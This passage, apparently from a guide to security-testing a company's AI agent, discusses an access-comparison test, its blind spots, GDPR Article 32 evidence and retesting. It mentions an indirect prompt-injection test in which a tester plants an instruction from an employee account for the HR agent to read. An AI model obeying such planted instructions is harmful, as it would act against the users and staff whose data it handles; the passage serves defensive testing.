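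This test adds the context, the channel and the loss of access to Oracle's comparison of two users. It would miss some faults, such as a stolen token or a vendor's hidden secret, and it detects oversharing only in folders where someone has planted a marker. Indirect prompt injection needs a further test, in which the tester uses the employee account to plant an instruction that the HR account's agent will read.

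Article 32 lists regular testing of security measures among the steps a company should take where appropriate, so the results are also useful evidence. Because they apply only to the configuration tested that day, the company should repeat the test when someone changes the agent's credential, connects a new source, replaces the model or shares the agent with a new group. It should also remove the fictitious employee, Tobias Quellmark, before the next payroll run.
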